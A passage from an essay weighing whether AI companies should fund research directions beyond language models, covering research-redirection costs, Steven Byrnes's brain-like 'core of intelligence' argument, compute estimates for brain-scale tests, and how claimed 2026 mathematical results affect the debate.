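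An earlier version of the study reported that getting a scientist to change research direction by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", took four times the usual funding, or about $1 million more a year. These figures come from its abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018).

AI companies could easily afford this. Redirecting 10,000 researchers at $1 million each would cost $10 billion a year, about 1 percent of current capital expenditure on AI. Myers also found that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost. And AI researchers change methods quickly once they see a better one. Within about two years of the Toronto result, nearly all the leading entries in the same contest used neural networks. The difficulty is getting people to work on a method before anyone has shown that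 it is better.

### What if the missing idea is cheap?

So far, the alternatives have looked like the current effort with fewer chips and fewer people. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, thinks the right alternative would need very few of either. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that there is a fairly simple "core of intelligence" that language models lack and nobody has yet discovered.

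Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. It has a similar structure throughout, and he believes it runs more or less one learning algorithm everywhere. The instructions for building the whole brain have to fit in the human genome, which is quite small. And the brain people used on the savannah was also capable of farming, science and space travel, without any redesign.

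Byrnes guesses that once such a method showed any sign of leading to AGI, it would take zero to 30 more person-years of research to produce an AI far better than people at almost everything. He notes that one well-known scenario based on language models requires millions of person-years for the same progress. He also thinks a single gaming graphics card might be enough to train an AI of human ability. He puts AGI "probably 5–25 years" away.

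At $1 million per person-year, the last stage would cost at most $30 million. Almost any investor could pay for that, so a larger prize would hardly speed it up. But Byrnes thinks most of the work comes earlier, while the method still looks irrelevant. That is also when the method has the most trouble attracting money.

The obvious objection is that neuroscientists have studied the brain for well over a century and have not found its learning algorithm, if it has a single one. Byrnes concedes that researchers have failed despite decades of work and billions of dollars, and that dozens of theories of the cortex contradict one another. He also concedes that very profitable technologies seldom appear suddenly many years after somebody could have invented them, though he offers a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases.

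Past attempts may have failed partly because nobody could afford to test a theory at full scale. Suppose an H100 chip runs at a quarter of its top speed and costs $2 an hour. Matching 30 years of a brain's activity would then cost between about $20 million and $2 billion, based on the brain estimates that Restrepo cites. A company with AMI's funding could run dozens of full-scale tests at the low estimate but could not afford even one at the high estimate. Computing has become much cheaper over the past 20 years, so the long record of failure is weaker evidence about the next decade than it seems.

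Critics also doubt that the last stage would be so short. Language models also have a core simple enough to explain in a textbook chapter, but companies needed years to make them as useful as they are now. The first version of a brain-like method would probably be inefficient, and its inventors could get results earlier by combining it with language models. The method would then improve over several years, and companies with large data centres would have a considerable advantage.

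### After the results of 2026

The question has become less urgent because the current route has gone further than many of its critics expected. Radical Ventures summarises the case for companies like Ineffable as the belief that language models only recombine what people already know and cannot discover anything. Demski, who was defending short timelines, wrote in 2025 that when he asked a language model to prove a new theorem, it usually produced a plausible proof with a basic logical error. Since then, systems built on language models have proved the Riemann hypothesis and solved dozens of other well-known problems.

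Some leading researchers remain unconvinced by language models. LeCun still called them a dead end in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, says they represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. His new company, Oak Lab, wants to build AI that keeps learning from its own experience.

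The new proofs don't settle this disagreement. A computer can check a proof, which gives an AI system clear feedback, while a café manager may not find out for months whether a decision was right. A robot plumber might also need something like LeCun's world models. The case for another research direction is now stronger for physical and messy work than for mathematics and programming.

It has also become harder to say what would count as another direction. Reasoning models already combine language models with reinforcement learning, the method Silver prefers. If companies add continual learning or world models in the same way, they may get past the limits of language models without abandoning them. That would fit the fourth premise, because companies could move their money gradually while still selling products.

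Language models might help to find their own replacement. Kahn reports that in 2025 Junhyuk Oh, who now leads reinforcement learning at Ineffable, was among the first researchers to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms. Byrnes expected language models to remain ordinary research tools, comparable to a search engine. He used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that can stay unsolved despite a large reward, and wasn't sure that even billions of dollars would have been enough to prove it. AI proved it 17 months later, which makes his prediction about research tools look too cautious. But a new learning algorithm is much slower to test than most proofs, because researchers may have to train a large system for weeks.
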